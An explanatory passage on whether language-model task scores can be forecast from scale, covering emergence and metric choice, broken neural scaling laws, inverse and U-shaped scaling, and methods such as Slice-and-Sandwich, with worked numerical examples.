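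Results on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a short passage, looked trendless for the *DataDecide* models, but a trend was easier to see for the models of Gadre and colleagues. Lourie, Hu and Cho attribute the difference to the range of losses in *DataDecide*, which was too narrow to show the trend clearly.

A bit of arithmetic shows how much the range matters. Let accuracy rise by $b$ points for each unit of improvement in loss, with random scatter of standard deviation $\sigma$ around the trend, and let the models' losses be spread evenly over a range of width $w$. The share of the variation that a straight line accounts for is then about

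$$R^2 = \frac{b^2w^2/12}{b^2w^2/12 + \sigma^2}$$

With a slope of $b = 10$ and noise of $\sigma = 2$, models that cover 2 units of loss give an $R^2$ of 0.89, and most people would call the task predictable. Models that cover only 0.4 units give an $R^2$ of 0.25, so their plot could easily end up in the trendless group even though the task and noise are the same. A narrow range can also make a nonmonotonic task look clean if all the models happen to be on the rising part.

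Of these three tasks, only CommonsenseQA seems to have changed in kind. MMLU changed in degree, and BoolQ probably changed only because the models were too similar to each other.

The paper's detailed examples support less than its introduction suggests. The introduction states that a falling trend under one set of conditions can become a rising one under another, and that a new functional form cannot remove such changes. None of the tasks discussed in detail has a score that falls throughout in one setting and rises throughout in another. CommonsenseQA comes closest, because its score falls over part of the range in one study and follows a clean trend in the other. For CoQA, the comparison between two training texts reverses, but the trend for each text does not. The July preprint reports the same experiments without either of those sentences from the introduction, so the stronger wording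 did not come from new results.

The inverse and nonmonotonic tasks among the 46 are better evidence of falling scores, since the models compared there came from one study and were evaluated with one set of tests. But CommonsenseQA is also in this group, and its irregularity disappeared when another team trained and tested the models. The same may be true of some of the other tasks, but ten shared tasks are too few to estimate how many.

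### Limitations and later disputes

Lourie, Hu and Cho name two limitations. Their data come from two existing projects, which may share unnoticed biases, and they claim only that task forecasts are unreliable *under current practice*. They think forecasting task scores could improve, much as training neural networks went from notoriously hard to routine as researchers learned how to design and optimize them. Until then, they advise developers to check for a predictable trend on each task and in their own setup, using plots and standard checks on whether a fit's errors look random.

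Two of the three authors have since pursued that possibility. Lourie and colleagues restated the 39 percent figure in 2026 and attributed part of the irregularity to the difficulty of tuning small models. They also note that a carefully chosen metric can reduce the irregularity but does not eliminate it. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* builds on the 2025 result too, taking it as a sign that no single family of formulas covers every task. Neither paper independently repeats the sorting.

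The most direct challenge comes from Apple. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* disputes the view that task forecasts are unreliable. It reports that if the number of training tokens per parameter stays fixed, a simple power law accurately describes the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tasks. Since the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, one can write such a law as

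$$-\ln \text{Acc} = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where $C$ is compute and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants to fit. For example, if a model scores 50 percent and each tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side, the next two scores are 71 and 84 percent. The Apple researchers validated their findings on models with up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion training tokens, using two mixtures of training text. They found that this direct method extrapolated better than going through the loss first, because errors in the two steps can compound. Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite.

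The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Lourie, Hu and Cho accept that predictable trends often exist, and found 18. The Apple researchers tested several popular tasks at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, which removed a source of variation that Gadre and colleagues had deliberately included. Their result shows that a controlled series of increasingly large training runs can give good forecasts on tasks like these, but it doesn't measure how many tasks follow predictable trends. With positive constants, accuracy under the Apple law can only rise with compute, so the law could not describe the fall in CommonsenseQA scores that Lourie, Hu and Cho found.

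## Why can a new formula not remove a change of direction?

A developer whose formula only allows scores to rise, as the Apple law does, could switch to one that also allows them to fall. This helps if the data already include the fall, but not if all the proxies come before it or if the proxy and the target differ in something the formula leaves out. Lourie, Hu and Cho assert in a single sentence that a new formula cannot remove changes of direction, but small examples can show why.

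### Rescaling the axes

Researchers often rescale the axes of a plot until the points lie on a straight line, which they can then extend. Lourie, Hu and Cho write the best case as

$$f(y) = a\,g(x) + b$$

where $x$ is the validation loss, $y$ is the task score, and $f$ and $g$ are *monotonic* transformations, meaning that each of them either always rises or always falls. The Apple law also fits this pattern, with compute in place of loss. Taking logarithms of both sides gives $\ln(-\ln \text{Acc}) = \ln A - \alpha \ln C$, which is a straight line in $\ln C$.

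A transformation $T$ is strictly increasing if $T(y_1) < T(y_2)$ whenever $y_1 < y_2$. Taking logarithms or squaring positive numbers are examples. If a larger model scores lower than a smaller one, its transformed score is therefore lower too. The invented nonmonotonic task in the previous section had scores of 30, 38, 44, 39 and 33. Their squares are 900, 1444, 1936, 1521 and 1089, which still peak at the third model. A strictly decreasing transformation, such as turning accuracy into error, flips the plot upside down, but the third model is still the best. Rescaling the horizontal axis moves the points sideways without changing their order. Since a straight line never changes direction, no choice of $f$ and $g$ can put these five scores on a straight line.

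Rescaling can change how steep a curve is, however, and that matters for emergence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives a very simple example. A hidden score grows smoothly with scale, and the test reports only whether it exceeds a threshold. The reported result jumps from 0 to 1 although the hidden score has no jump. (A threshold is not strictly increasing, because it gives many different scores the same result. It can hide a rise or a fall, but it can't turn one into the other.)

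All of this applies to the number the developer wants to forecast, which is usually an average over many questions. Transforming each question's result *before* averaging is different and can reverse a trend. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 on each of two questions, while a larger model gives it 0.9 on one and 0.2 on the other. The average probability rises from 0.50 to 0.55, but the average logarithm of the probability falls from −0.69 to −0.86, because the logarithm gives more weight to the drop to 0.2. Neither average is a rescaling of the other, because they depend on the individual results in different ways.

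### Changing the measure

Much of the debate about emergence is over whether a jump survives when researchers score the same answers with another measure. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported jumps come from the choice of metric. They assumed that a model's loss per token falls as a power law in its number of parameters, so its probability $p$ of getting a token right rises smoothly. If an answer has $m$ tokens and the test accepts only exact matches, then

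$$\text{Acc} \approx p^m$$

This treats errors on different tokens as independent, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo say isn't true but works well enough as an approximation. The expected number of wrong tokens is $m(1-p)$. With $m = 5$, four invented models would get these results:

| Probability of getting one token right | Exact matches | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.03% | 4.0 |
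| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

The exact-match column looks like emergence, while the last column improves steadily from the start. A small test can also make a weak model seem to have no ability. On 1,000 questions, the weakest model would get 0.3 exact matches on average, so it would most likely score zero.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this on four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped with model size. When they scored the same outputs by *token edit distance*, roughly the number of tokens that must change to make the answer correct, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks,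 they found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities an earlier researcher had labelled by hand appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy.

This is good evidence that exact-match scoring can exaggerate a jump. But both measures in the table improve whenever $p$ does, so switching between them can change how steep a trend looks but can't turn a falling score into a rising one.

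The main reply came from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They plotted task scores against pretraining loss for models they had trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On MMLU and on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, accuracy stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. The probability the models assigned to the right answer, a measure with no threshold, began to improve at about the same loss.

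The *Brier score* gave a less clear result. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the right option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had found that jumps in LaMDA, a family of Google models, disappeared under this score. Du and colleagues found that it improved in their models even before the loss reached 2.2, but they point out that a model can improve its score without gaining any knowledge. On a question with four options, a model that gives each one 25 percent gets a Brier score of 0.75. A model that puts 70 percent on a random option and 10 percent on each of the others gets 1.02 on average. The second model could improve from 1.02 to 0.75 by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. A smoothly improving Brier score therefore doesn't show that the ability was growing all along.

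Other critics found jumps that remain under continuous metrics. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script as examples. It also objects to the formula that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used to detect emergence in BIG-Bench, which divides the range of the scores by the typical step between neighbouring models. Four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent get 8.5 on this formula, too low to count as emergence despite the leap at the end. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports training the same small model on addition repeatedly, from different random starting points. Performance was measured by the largest loss on any token of the answer, which is a continuous quantity. The results still fell into separate clusters, so an all-or-nothing metric can't be the whole explanation.

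Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo define emergence by two properties, sharpness and unpredictability. Their criticism of sharpness has held up better than that of unpredictability. Even in the results of Du and colleagues, scores climb gradually rather than jump once the loss falls below 2.2. But the scores at higher losses gave no indication of where the curve would bend.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined how a change of measure affects the trend itself, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For every question, the researchers calculated the correlation between a model's training compute and its score. On the harder part of ARC, about 90 percent of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the logarithm of the probability that the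 model gives the right answer out of everything it could write next. Replacing the logarithm with the probability left the rank correlations unchanged because the transformation is strictly increasing. When the researchers then divided that probability by the total probability of the listed options, only 40 percent of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. The correlations for accuracy were weaker still.

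The division brings the probabilities of the wrong answers into the calculation. If a model gives the right one of four options a probability of 0.4, it gets the question right when the other three have 0.2 each, but wrong when one of them has 0.6. The probability of the right answer can even rise while accuracy falls. For example, a small model that gives the right answer 0.02 and the most likely wrong answer 0.01 chooses correctly. A larger model that gives them 0.05 and 0.08 chooses the wrong answer, even though it gives the right one more than twice the probability that the small model did.

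A developer who switches from accuracy to the probability of the right answer may therefore get a curve that rises smoothly. But accuracy is still falling, so if the product has to choose right answers, the new curve does not forecast how often it will do so.

### A turn beyond the data

Suppose the developer keeps the original score and looks for a better curve. Let $s$ be the number of tenfold increases in compute since the smallest proxy, and consider two possible curves for an error rate:

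$$f(s) = 0.50 - 0.05s$$

$$g(s) = f(s) + 0.15\max(0,\, s-3)$$

The curves are identical up to $s = 3$, and the error falls from 50 to 35 percent. At $s = 5$, $f$ gives an error of 25 percent and $g$ gives 55 percent, which is worse than the smallest proxy's 50 percent. A developer with proxies at $s = 0, 1, 2$ and 3 can't tell which curve is right, because every measurement fits both. In such a case, statisticians say that the data do not *identify* the curve.

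The usual check of testing a fit on held-out data doesn't help, because a line fitted to the first three proxies would predict the fourth perfectly even if $g$ were the true curve. The developer can't dismiss $g$ for looking contrived either. Any curve that fits the proxies has rivals that fit equally well, which one can make by adding a function that is zero up to the largest proxy and takes any values beyond it. To choose between them, the developer needs something other than the fit, such as a theory or a record of similar extrapolations that worked. Pretraining loss has a fairly good record of this kind, but most individual tasks don't.

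Mlodozeniec and Frei showed that extrapolations can differ widely even when the formula is correct and only its constants are uncertain. Here, the developer doesn't know the direction even though the measurements are exact.

Real measurements are noisy, and real bends are often rounded. If $g$ starts to curve a little early, its error at $s = 3$ might be 36 percent instead of 35. At an error rate near 35 percent, a test with 1,000 questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.35 \times 0.65/1000}$, or about 1.5 points. Chance could easily produce a difference of 1 point, so the developer would probably miss the bend. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 9,000 questions.

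Du and colleagues, for example, trained 28 fairly small models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on up to 500 billion tokens each. All scored close to chance on MMLU, C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. The scores rose only in three much longer training runs, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, which brought the loss below 2.2. Someone with only the 28 models could have fitted a flat line to the scores on each task and found nothing wrong with it. König and colleagues say this problem follows from the definition of emergence, because proxies below the threshold can't show the behaviour.

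In these cases the hidden change was an improvement. The same argument applies to a score that begins to fall, because the argument only requires the change to come after the last proxy.

### One curve for two settings

The sentence in Lourie, Hu and Cho is about setting reversals, which are a problem even when the data cover every scale of interest.

Suppose accuracy follows $y = 0.40 + 0.05s$ with one question format and $y = 0.60 - 0.05s$ with another. At $s = 0$ the two accuracies are 0.40 and 0.60. A formula whose only input is $s$ gives a single value there, so it misses at least one of them by 0.10 or more, whatever its functional form. If the developer has equally many results from each format, the curve with the smallest squared error is a flat line at 0.50. More data of the same kind wouldn't improve the fit, and someone looking at the combined plot might well conclude that the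 task has no trend.

What the formula needs is another variable. Let $z$ be 0 for the first format and 1 for the second. Then

$$y = 0.40 + 0.05s + z\,(0.20 - 0.10s)$$

fits both exactly. The term in brackets has to contain $s$, because a constant would move the line up or down without changing its slope. To estimate that term, the developer must test models of at least two sizes with each format. If nobody has tried the second format, the data contain no information about the −0.10, and the developer is back to guessing.

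For CoQA, the missing variables are known to be the training text and the validation text, which both affect how loss relates to score. The missing variables for CommonsenseQA are harder to identify because the two studies of it differed in several ways at once. A variable for "which study" would fit both trends, but a third team couldn't use it to predict which trend its own models would follow.

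The developer may also have measured the missing variable and then lost it by averaging. Two models can have the same average loss on a validation text even though one predicts every token moderately well and the other predicts most tokens very well and a few very badly. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* reports that a learned predictor forecast task scores better when given the loss on each token than when given only averages.

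### Broken neural scaling laws

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed the best-known formula that can change direction. They first proved that four functional forms from earlier work can't. For a simple power law, $y = ax^b$, the slope is $abx^{b-1}$, which has the same sign for every positive $x$. Their own formula joins several power laws smoothly:

$$y = a + \frac{b}{x^{c_0}}\,B_1(x)\cdots B_n(x), \qquad B_i(x) = \frac{1}{\bigl(1 + (x/d_i)^{1/f_i}\bigr)^{c_i f_i}}$$

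Here $x$ is the quantity that grows, such as compute or the amount of data, and $y$ is the measured result. The formula has one factor $B_i$ for each of the $n$ breaks, and with $n = 0$ it is an ordinary power law plus the constant $a$. On a plot of $y - a$ against $x$ with logarithmic axes, each segment is nearly straight. The first segment has slope $-c_0$, and the break near $x = d_i$ changes the slope by $-c_i$. A smaller $f_i$ makes the break sharper.

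With one break, the curve falls and then rises if $c_0$ is positive and $c_0 + c_1$ is negative. The table shows invented error rates for two such curves, both with $a = 0$, $b = 0.5$, $c_0 = 0.1$, $c_1 = -0.3$ and $d_1 = 1000$. The break is sharp in one ($f_1 = 0.2$) and gradual in the other ($f_1 = 1$).

| $x$ | No break | Sharp break | Gradual break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
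| 10 | 39.7% | 39.7% | 39.8% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 31.5% | 32.5% |
| 1,000 | 25.1% | 26.1% | 30.9% |
| 10,000 | 19.9% | 39.7% | 40.9% |
| 100,000 | 15.8% | 62.9% | 63.1% |

The new formula can describe all three columns. But at $x = 100$ the sharp break has changed the result by less than one part in a million, so if that is the developer's largest proxy, no fit could recover $c_1$, $d_1$ or $f_1$. The gradual break has changed the result there by 0.9 points, which is less than the standard error of a 1,000-question test. Each break also adds three constants to the original three, and a ladder of four or five proxies can't determine six.

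When the proxies include points near a break, the formula works well. Caballero and colleagues compared it with the four older forms by fitting each to results from smaller training sets and predicting the results for larger ones. It extrapolated best on 69 percent of the image-classification tasks and 75 percent of the language tasks, while the runner-up led on 14 and 10 percent. It also fit *double descent*, in which the error falls, rises and falls again as models grow, for transformers that translate text. In one appendix, Caballero and colleagues report accurate extrapolations to scales more than 100,000 times larger than the largest in the fit. Extrapolation over a long distance can therefore be accurate if no new break lies along the way.

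Caballero and colleagues also tested how early on a curve they could predict the rest of it. They trained very small transformers to add four-digit numbers, using training sets of different sizes and averaging over more than 1,000 runs at each size. The results began to improve much faster at around 415 training examples. To predict the rest of the curve accurately, they needed some runs with at least 720 examples, about 1.7 times that number. When they removed the noise by generating points from the fitted formula itself, they still needed points up to 415, even though the formula was exactly right for those points.

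"Broken Neural Scaling Laws" states that "there does not (currently) exist a way to extrapolate" past a sufficiently sharp break well beyond the largest fitted point. It states this limit plainly, although its formula is often cited as the solution to irregular scaling. The paper also acknowledges that the formula can fit any smooth curve in one variable if it has enough segments, so a close fit is weak evidence that the formula is correct. The extrapolation tests are much better evidence.

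The broken law still has only one input, so it doesn't solve the problem of settings. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* tested it for predicting task accuracy from validation loss, using the true loss rather than a predicted one so that errors could come only from the conversion to accuracy. The law's error was around four times higher on two model families left out of the fit than on new runs of models included in it. An ordinary S-curve did about as badly. Averaged over all the test conditions, the broken law had a smaller error than the S-curve on four of ten standard tasks and a larger one on six, so its extra flexibility didn't reliably help.

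### Signs of a turn before it happens

The claim that a new formula can't remove a change of direction applies only to forecasts that use nothing but past values of the score. A developer who measures something else, or has a good theory, may be able to predict a turn that the score doesn't yet show.

Suppose each larger model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question 1.5 times the probability that the previous model did, and gives the most tempting wrong answer twice the probability. The first model gives them 0.020 and 0.005, the second 0.030 and 0.010, and the third 0.045 and 0.020. All three models answer correctly, so their accuracy stays at 100 percent. But the ratio of the two probabilities falls from 4 to 3 to 2.25, and if it keeps shrinking by a quarter each time, it will drop below 1 at the sixth model, which will get the question wrong. Measuring the wrong answer's probability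 as well therefore makes it possible to predict the reversal by ordinary extrapolation.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest forecasting accuracy in roughly this way, with a separate trend for the probability of each wrong answer to each question. They found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together with compute, which is encouraging, but that the probabilities of wrong answers varied by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the right one. They leave open whether anyone can fit such trends accurately enough. Averaging over questions before fitting the trends wouldn't work, because a wrong answer lowers accuracy only on questions where it becomes more probable than the right one.

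Theory can help by specifying what to measure. In Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's mathematical model, accuracy on a five-token answer is the fifth power of accuracy on one token. A developer who measures 50 percent on single tokens can expect about 3 percent on whole answers, and if single-token accuracy is projected to reach 95 percent, the forecast for whole answers is 77 percent. No curve fitted to a few whole-answer scores near zero could support that forecast. This approach replaces an assumption about the score with assumptions about how the model produces it, namely that errors are roughly independent and that single-token accuracy will keep rising. The developer can at least test these assumptions on small models by checking whether accuracy falls with answer length as the theory predicts. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found that it did for arithmetic.

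## Why do some scores fall and then rise as models grow?

A developer looking for early signs of a turn needs some idea of what could cause one. Much of the early evidence comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse (McKenzie et al., 2023, *Inverse Scaling*). The organisers judged submissions partly by how strongly scores fell as models grew and whether this happened in different models. Eleven tasks won prizes. The largest model in the results had 280 billion parameters.

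McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes of falling scores. In each, a larger model can do worse because it has become better at something other than the intended task. A model may repeat memorised text instead of following its instructions, for example by ending a proverb in the usual way when the prompt asks for a new ending. It may imitate mistakes that are common in its training text. The examples in the prompt may be correct but misleading. If every sensible bet in them wins and every foolish one loses, the model may learn to judge a bet by its outcome. Finally, the task may contain a *distractor task*, an easier task that resembles the real one but has a different answer.

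### How a distractor produces a U

One of the prize tasks, NeQA, adds a negation to ordinary multiple-choice questions. Suppose such a test has two options per question. Let $q$ be the share of questions for which the model knows the underlying fact, and $n$ the share of those on which it also takes the "not" into account. If it doesn't know the fact, it guesses. If it knows the fact but ignores the "not", it picks the wrong option. Its accuracy is then

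$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1-q}{2} + qn = 0.5 + q\,(n - 0.5)$$

The table shows four invented models, from smallest to largest.

| Knows the fact ($q$) | Handles the "not" ($n$) | Accuracy without negation | Accuracy with negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 55% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 80% | 26% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 90% | 42% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 95% | 86% |

The score on negated questions falls by 20 points before it recovers, even though neither ability gets worse. While $n$ is below one half, each additional fact the model knows lowers its score.

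*U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) gives an example from MMLU. The question asks in which direction heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics, and the right answer is "cold to hot without external energy". Models below a certain amount of training compute gave this answer an average probability of 18 percent, the lowest of the four options. They gave 29 percent to the option that would be right without the "doesn't", but they also gave 29 percent to "cold to hot ever", so ignoring the negation can't fully explain the result.

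### Eleven tasks on a larger model

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, ran the eleven prize tasks on PaLM, a family of Google models, at 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Training the largest took about five times as much compute as any model in the contest's results. Scores still fell steadily with size on only four tasks. On six, they fell and then rose, and on one they rose throughout.

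Extending the initial decline to 540 billion parameters would have predicted the wrong direction on those six tasks. The declines on another four had not reversed by that size, so it would also have been wrong to expect every decline to reverse. Repetitive Algebra improved throughout, which shows that even the initial decline may not carry over from one model family to another.

The largest model can still do badly on a task where scores follow a U-shape. On two of the six tasks, Resisting Correction and Modus Tollens, the 540-billion-parameter model scored about the same as the smallest model or worse. On NeQA, the best model scored near chance. The evidence for the U-shape is also fairly weak, since four models give only three steps in size, and the rise in each U can span only one or two of them.

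Wei and colleagues suggest that distractor tasks explain the U-shaped curves. Small models can do neither the distractor nor the real task, medium-sized models can do only the distractor, and large models can ignore it and do the real task. They call this hypothesis speculative, but if it is right, a worked example should help by showing that the distractor's answer is wrong, so they put one before each question. Scores on four tasks had previously fallen steadily as models grew. With the example, three of those curves became U-shaped and one became flat, and the largest model improved on all four tasks.

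They then added step-by-step reasoning to the solved example, a technique called *chain-of-thought prompting*. Scores on four tasks, including NeQA, now rose with size, though on one of the four, Redefine, this was mainly because the smaller models did worse than before. On Modus Tollens, models of every size were almost perfect. These results support the distractor hypothesis, though the reasoning could also help in other ways. They also show that changing the prompt can cause a setting reversal.

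### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

A score can also stay flat because larger models do better on some questions and worse on others. Wu and Lo looked for this pattern in the results of 56 models on the 14,042 questions in MMLU. They first judged by eye that accuracy takes off at about $3 \times 10^{22}$ operations of training compute. Then they sorted the questions into ten equal groups by how well the models below that threshold had done on them.

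Their score for a question uses $p$, the right option's share of the probability that the model gives to all the listed options:

$$S = -(p-1)^2$$

The best possible score is 0 and the worst is −1. A model that divides its probability evenly among four options scores −0.56.

Scores on the hardest questions fell with compute and then rose, while scores on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. For example, one easy question was what people make from cacao seeds. Of three Pythia models trained on the same text in the same order, the one with 70 million parameters gave "chocolate" a probability of 37 percent (a score of −0.40), the one with 160 million gave it 71 percent (−0.08), and the one with 1 billion gave it 32 percent (−0.46).

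The invented scores below show how the two trends can hide each other.

| Model, smallest to largest | Easy half | Hard half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.40 | −0.60 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −0.30 | −0.70 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.40 | −0.60 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.20 | −0.50 | −0.35 |
| 5 | −0.10 | −0.35 | −0.23 |

The total score rises sharply once scores on the easy questions stop falling, because scores on the easy and hard questions then improve together. Wu and Lo found that the two changes roughly coincided. They report opposing trends on easy and hard questions, some of them mild, in six tasks with emergence. They suggest that distractors cause the trend on hard questions and that double descent causes the trend on easy ones, because the curves have a similar shape. They don't test either explanation directly.

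Part of the pattern could come from how the questions were sorted. Suppose three models know nothing about a set of four-option questions. The smallest and the largest give every option 25 percent, while the middle one gives 70 percent to an option picked at random and 10 percent to each of the others. If we sort the questions by the models' average score, the ones the middle model guessed right count as easy, with scores of −0.56, −0.09 and −0.56 from the smallest model to the largest. The rest count as hard, with scores of −0.56, −0.81 and −0.56. The easy questions show a hump and the hard ones a U, although no model has learned or forgotten anything. The Pythia models look a little like this, since the largest of the three gave no option in the cacao question more than 32 percent.

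Wu and Lo averaged over many models, so this could explain their result only if the models tend to make the same guesses, perhaps because they favour the same option letter. They did not find the same result on three tasks where scores improve steadily, including HellaSwag. This is some evidence that the sorting didn't create the result, but small models also guess less on those tasks. Sorting the questions by how many people get them right would be a better test. This problem doesn't affect the improvement above the threshold, because the larger models weren't used to sort the questions.

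The U also depends on the measure. Accuracy, unlike $S$, showed no clear U on the hardest questions because it stayed near zero. When Wu and Lo used the right option's raw probability instead of its share, the declines disappeared on two of the tasks, arithmetic and Persian-QA.

### Slice-and-Sandwich

Wu and Lo built a forecasting method, *Slice-and-Sandwich*, on this observation. It sorts the questions into three groups by difficulty and uses only models below the take-off. It fits one curve to the easy group's scores and another to the hard group's, and extends both to larger models. It then averages the two curves, assuming the total score lies between them, and converts the average into accuracy using a straight line fitted to the same small models. Finally, it shifts the forecast by a constant so that its average over the small models is correct.

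Wu and Lo compared Slice-and-Sandwich's forecasts with those of an ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models' accuracy. On MMLU, only Slice-and-Sandwich forecast the coming rise. On arithmetic, the S-curve looked reasonable but missed the acceleration. On analogical similarity, where accuracy had been declining slightly, the S-curve forecast a flat line, while Slice-and-Sandwich correctly forecast a rise but somewhat overestimated its size. Wu and Lo judged the forecasts by plotting them against the larger models' scores, so the comparison shows which method got the shape right but not how many points each forecast was off by.

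The method works best when the small models' scores have already changed direction. In the invented table, scores on the hard questions begin to recover at the third model, so a developer with only three models could see the recovery even though the total is still flat. But the forecast also depends heavily on the choice of curve. Wu and Lo use a second-degree polynomial for the hard questions because they expect those scores to fall and then rise, and a fifth-degree one for the easy questions because they expect those scores to rise, dip and rise again. Once a second-degree polynomial has turned from falling to rising, it rises faster and faster. Fitted to the first three hard scores (−0.60, −0.70 and −0.60), it predicts −0.30 for the fourth model and +0.20 for the fifth, which is above the maximum possible score of 0.

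Forecasts sometimes failed with other curves or cutoffs. Higher-degree polynomials forecast poorly, and a third-degree curve for the easy questions was too flat on Persian-QA. On MMLU, the fifth-degree curve failed when the largest model in the fit had about 1.6 times less compute. Wu and Lo also knew where the take-off was because they had the larger models' results, which a developer making a real forecast wouldn't have.

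### Do large models talk themselves into errors?

Hakim (2026) proposes in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* that large models sometimes do worse than small ones because they write too much. Hakim ran 31 models on 1,485 problems from five standard tests. On 115 of them, models with up to 10 billion parameters beat models with 70 billion or more by over 5 points, and by 28 points on average.

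Hakim then asked three small and four large models to solve the 115 problems again, this time with short answers. The large models' typical answer shrank from 197 to 78 tokens, and their accuracy rose from 40 to 67 percent. The small models' accuracy fell from 84 to 81 percent. The table gives the small models' lead in percentage points for each test.

| Test | Problems | Lead with the usual prompt | Lead with short answers |
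|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| MMLU (science and mathematics) | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| BoolQ | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 |

Short answers reversed the ranking on two of the five tests, which together contribute 24 of the 115 problems. On one of them, GSM8K, the reversal amounts to one problem out of 13.

Picking problems because small models won them probably inflates the effect. Suppose each large model has a 90 percent chance of solving any given problem and each small model has a 75 percent chance, independently of the others. Hakim's text gives the number of models with 70 billion parameters or more as eleven, but the list of models contains only four. With four, two or more would fail on about 5 percent of problems, and the small models would almost always lead by over 5 points on those. That is about 75 of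 1,485 problems, not counting those on which just one large model fails. With eleven large models, there would be fewer such leads. Real models' errors aren't independent, so this isn't an estimate of how many of the 115 problems are due to luck, but it shows that the number could be large.

The same selection affects the experiment with short answers. Its baseline used the prompt that had identified the problems, and the models always chose the most probable next token, so they would mostly have repeated the same failures. Any new prompt gives them another chance to answer correctly. Large models were 79 percent accurate on ordinary problems, according to an appendix, so the rise from 40 to 67 percent could be largely a return toward their usual accuracy. Asking for only the answer, without reasoning, also raised their accuracy, to 62 percent.

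On the other hand, the small models hardly got worse with the new prompt, which suggests that they really can solve most of these problems. Long answers may well hurt large models on some of them. Hakim calls the 67 percent reduction in the overall lead an upper bound, because the large models had done especially badly at the start. A better test would select the problems with one set of models and measure the effect on another, or compare short answers with an unrelated rewording of the prompt.

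### Models that read images

Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) deal with selection more carefully in *On the Limits of Scale*. They tested 19 models from four families of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Within each family, they compared every pair of models on each type of question. The smaller model's net lead is $a - b$, where $a$ is the number of questions that only the smaller model answered correctly and $b$ is the number that only the larger one did. They recorded a case of inverse scaling if the lead was at least 5 and the pair shared at least 20 questions.

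Saxena and colleagues found that the smaller model led by 5 or more in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6 percent, while the larger model led by that much in 48 percent. To check for luck, they asked how often a lead would arise if each question that only one model got right were equally likely to be answered correctly by either. Taken one at a time, 133 of the smaller models' 375 leads passed the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. Only 16 remained after a correction for all 10,434 comparisons, although the correction can also reject real effects. Of the larger models' leads, 2,478 passed the same test.

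Some cases of inverse scaling, where larger models score worse than smaller ones, are real, and in the strongest cases the drop is large. In a jigsaw task, where the model has to find the missing piece of a picture, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 84 percent and one with 32 billion scored 62 percent. Reversing the order of the options reduced the smaller model's lead but didn't eliminate it. Thirteen types of question showed inverse scaling in at least three of the four model families, which would be unlikely if all the cases were due to chance.

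Saxena and colleagues then had both models in each pair reason step by step. The smaller model's median lead fell from 8 questions to 0, but 96 of the 375 cases remained. Some of this drop probably comes from selection too, since the cases had been chosen for their large leads. Some also comes from the smaller model getting worse, which happened in 251 cases. Reasoning helped most on university exam questions, where under 8 percent of the cases in the main test set remained, compared with 42 percent on BLINK, the visual perception test that includes the jigsaws. This may be because thinking longer doesn't help a model that has misread the image, but the researchers didn't test this.

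These cases are weaker evidence about the effect of size itself, because models in the same family may also differ in their training data and in the component that processes images. In 666 comparisons between the smallest and largest models in three of the families, the smaller one led by 5 or more only 9 times. Most of the reversals are therefore local dips rather than long declines.

### Which causes are visible in small models?

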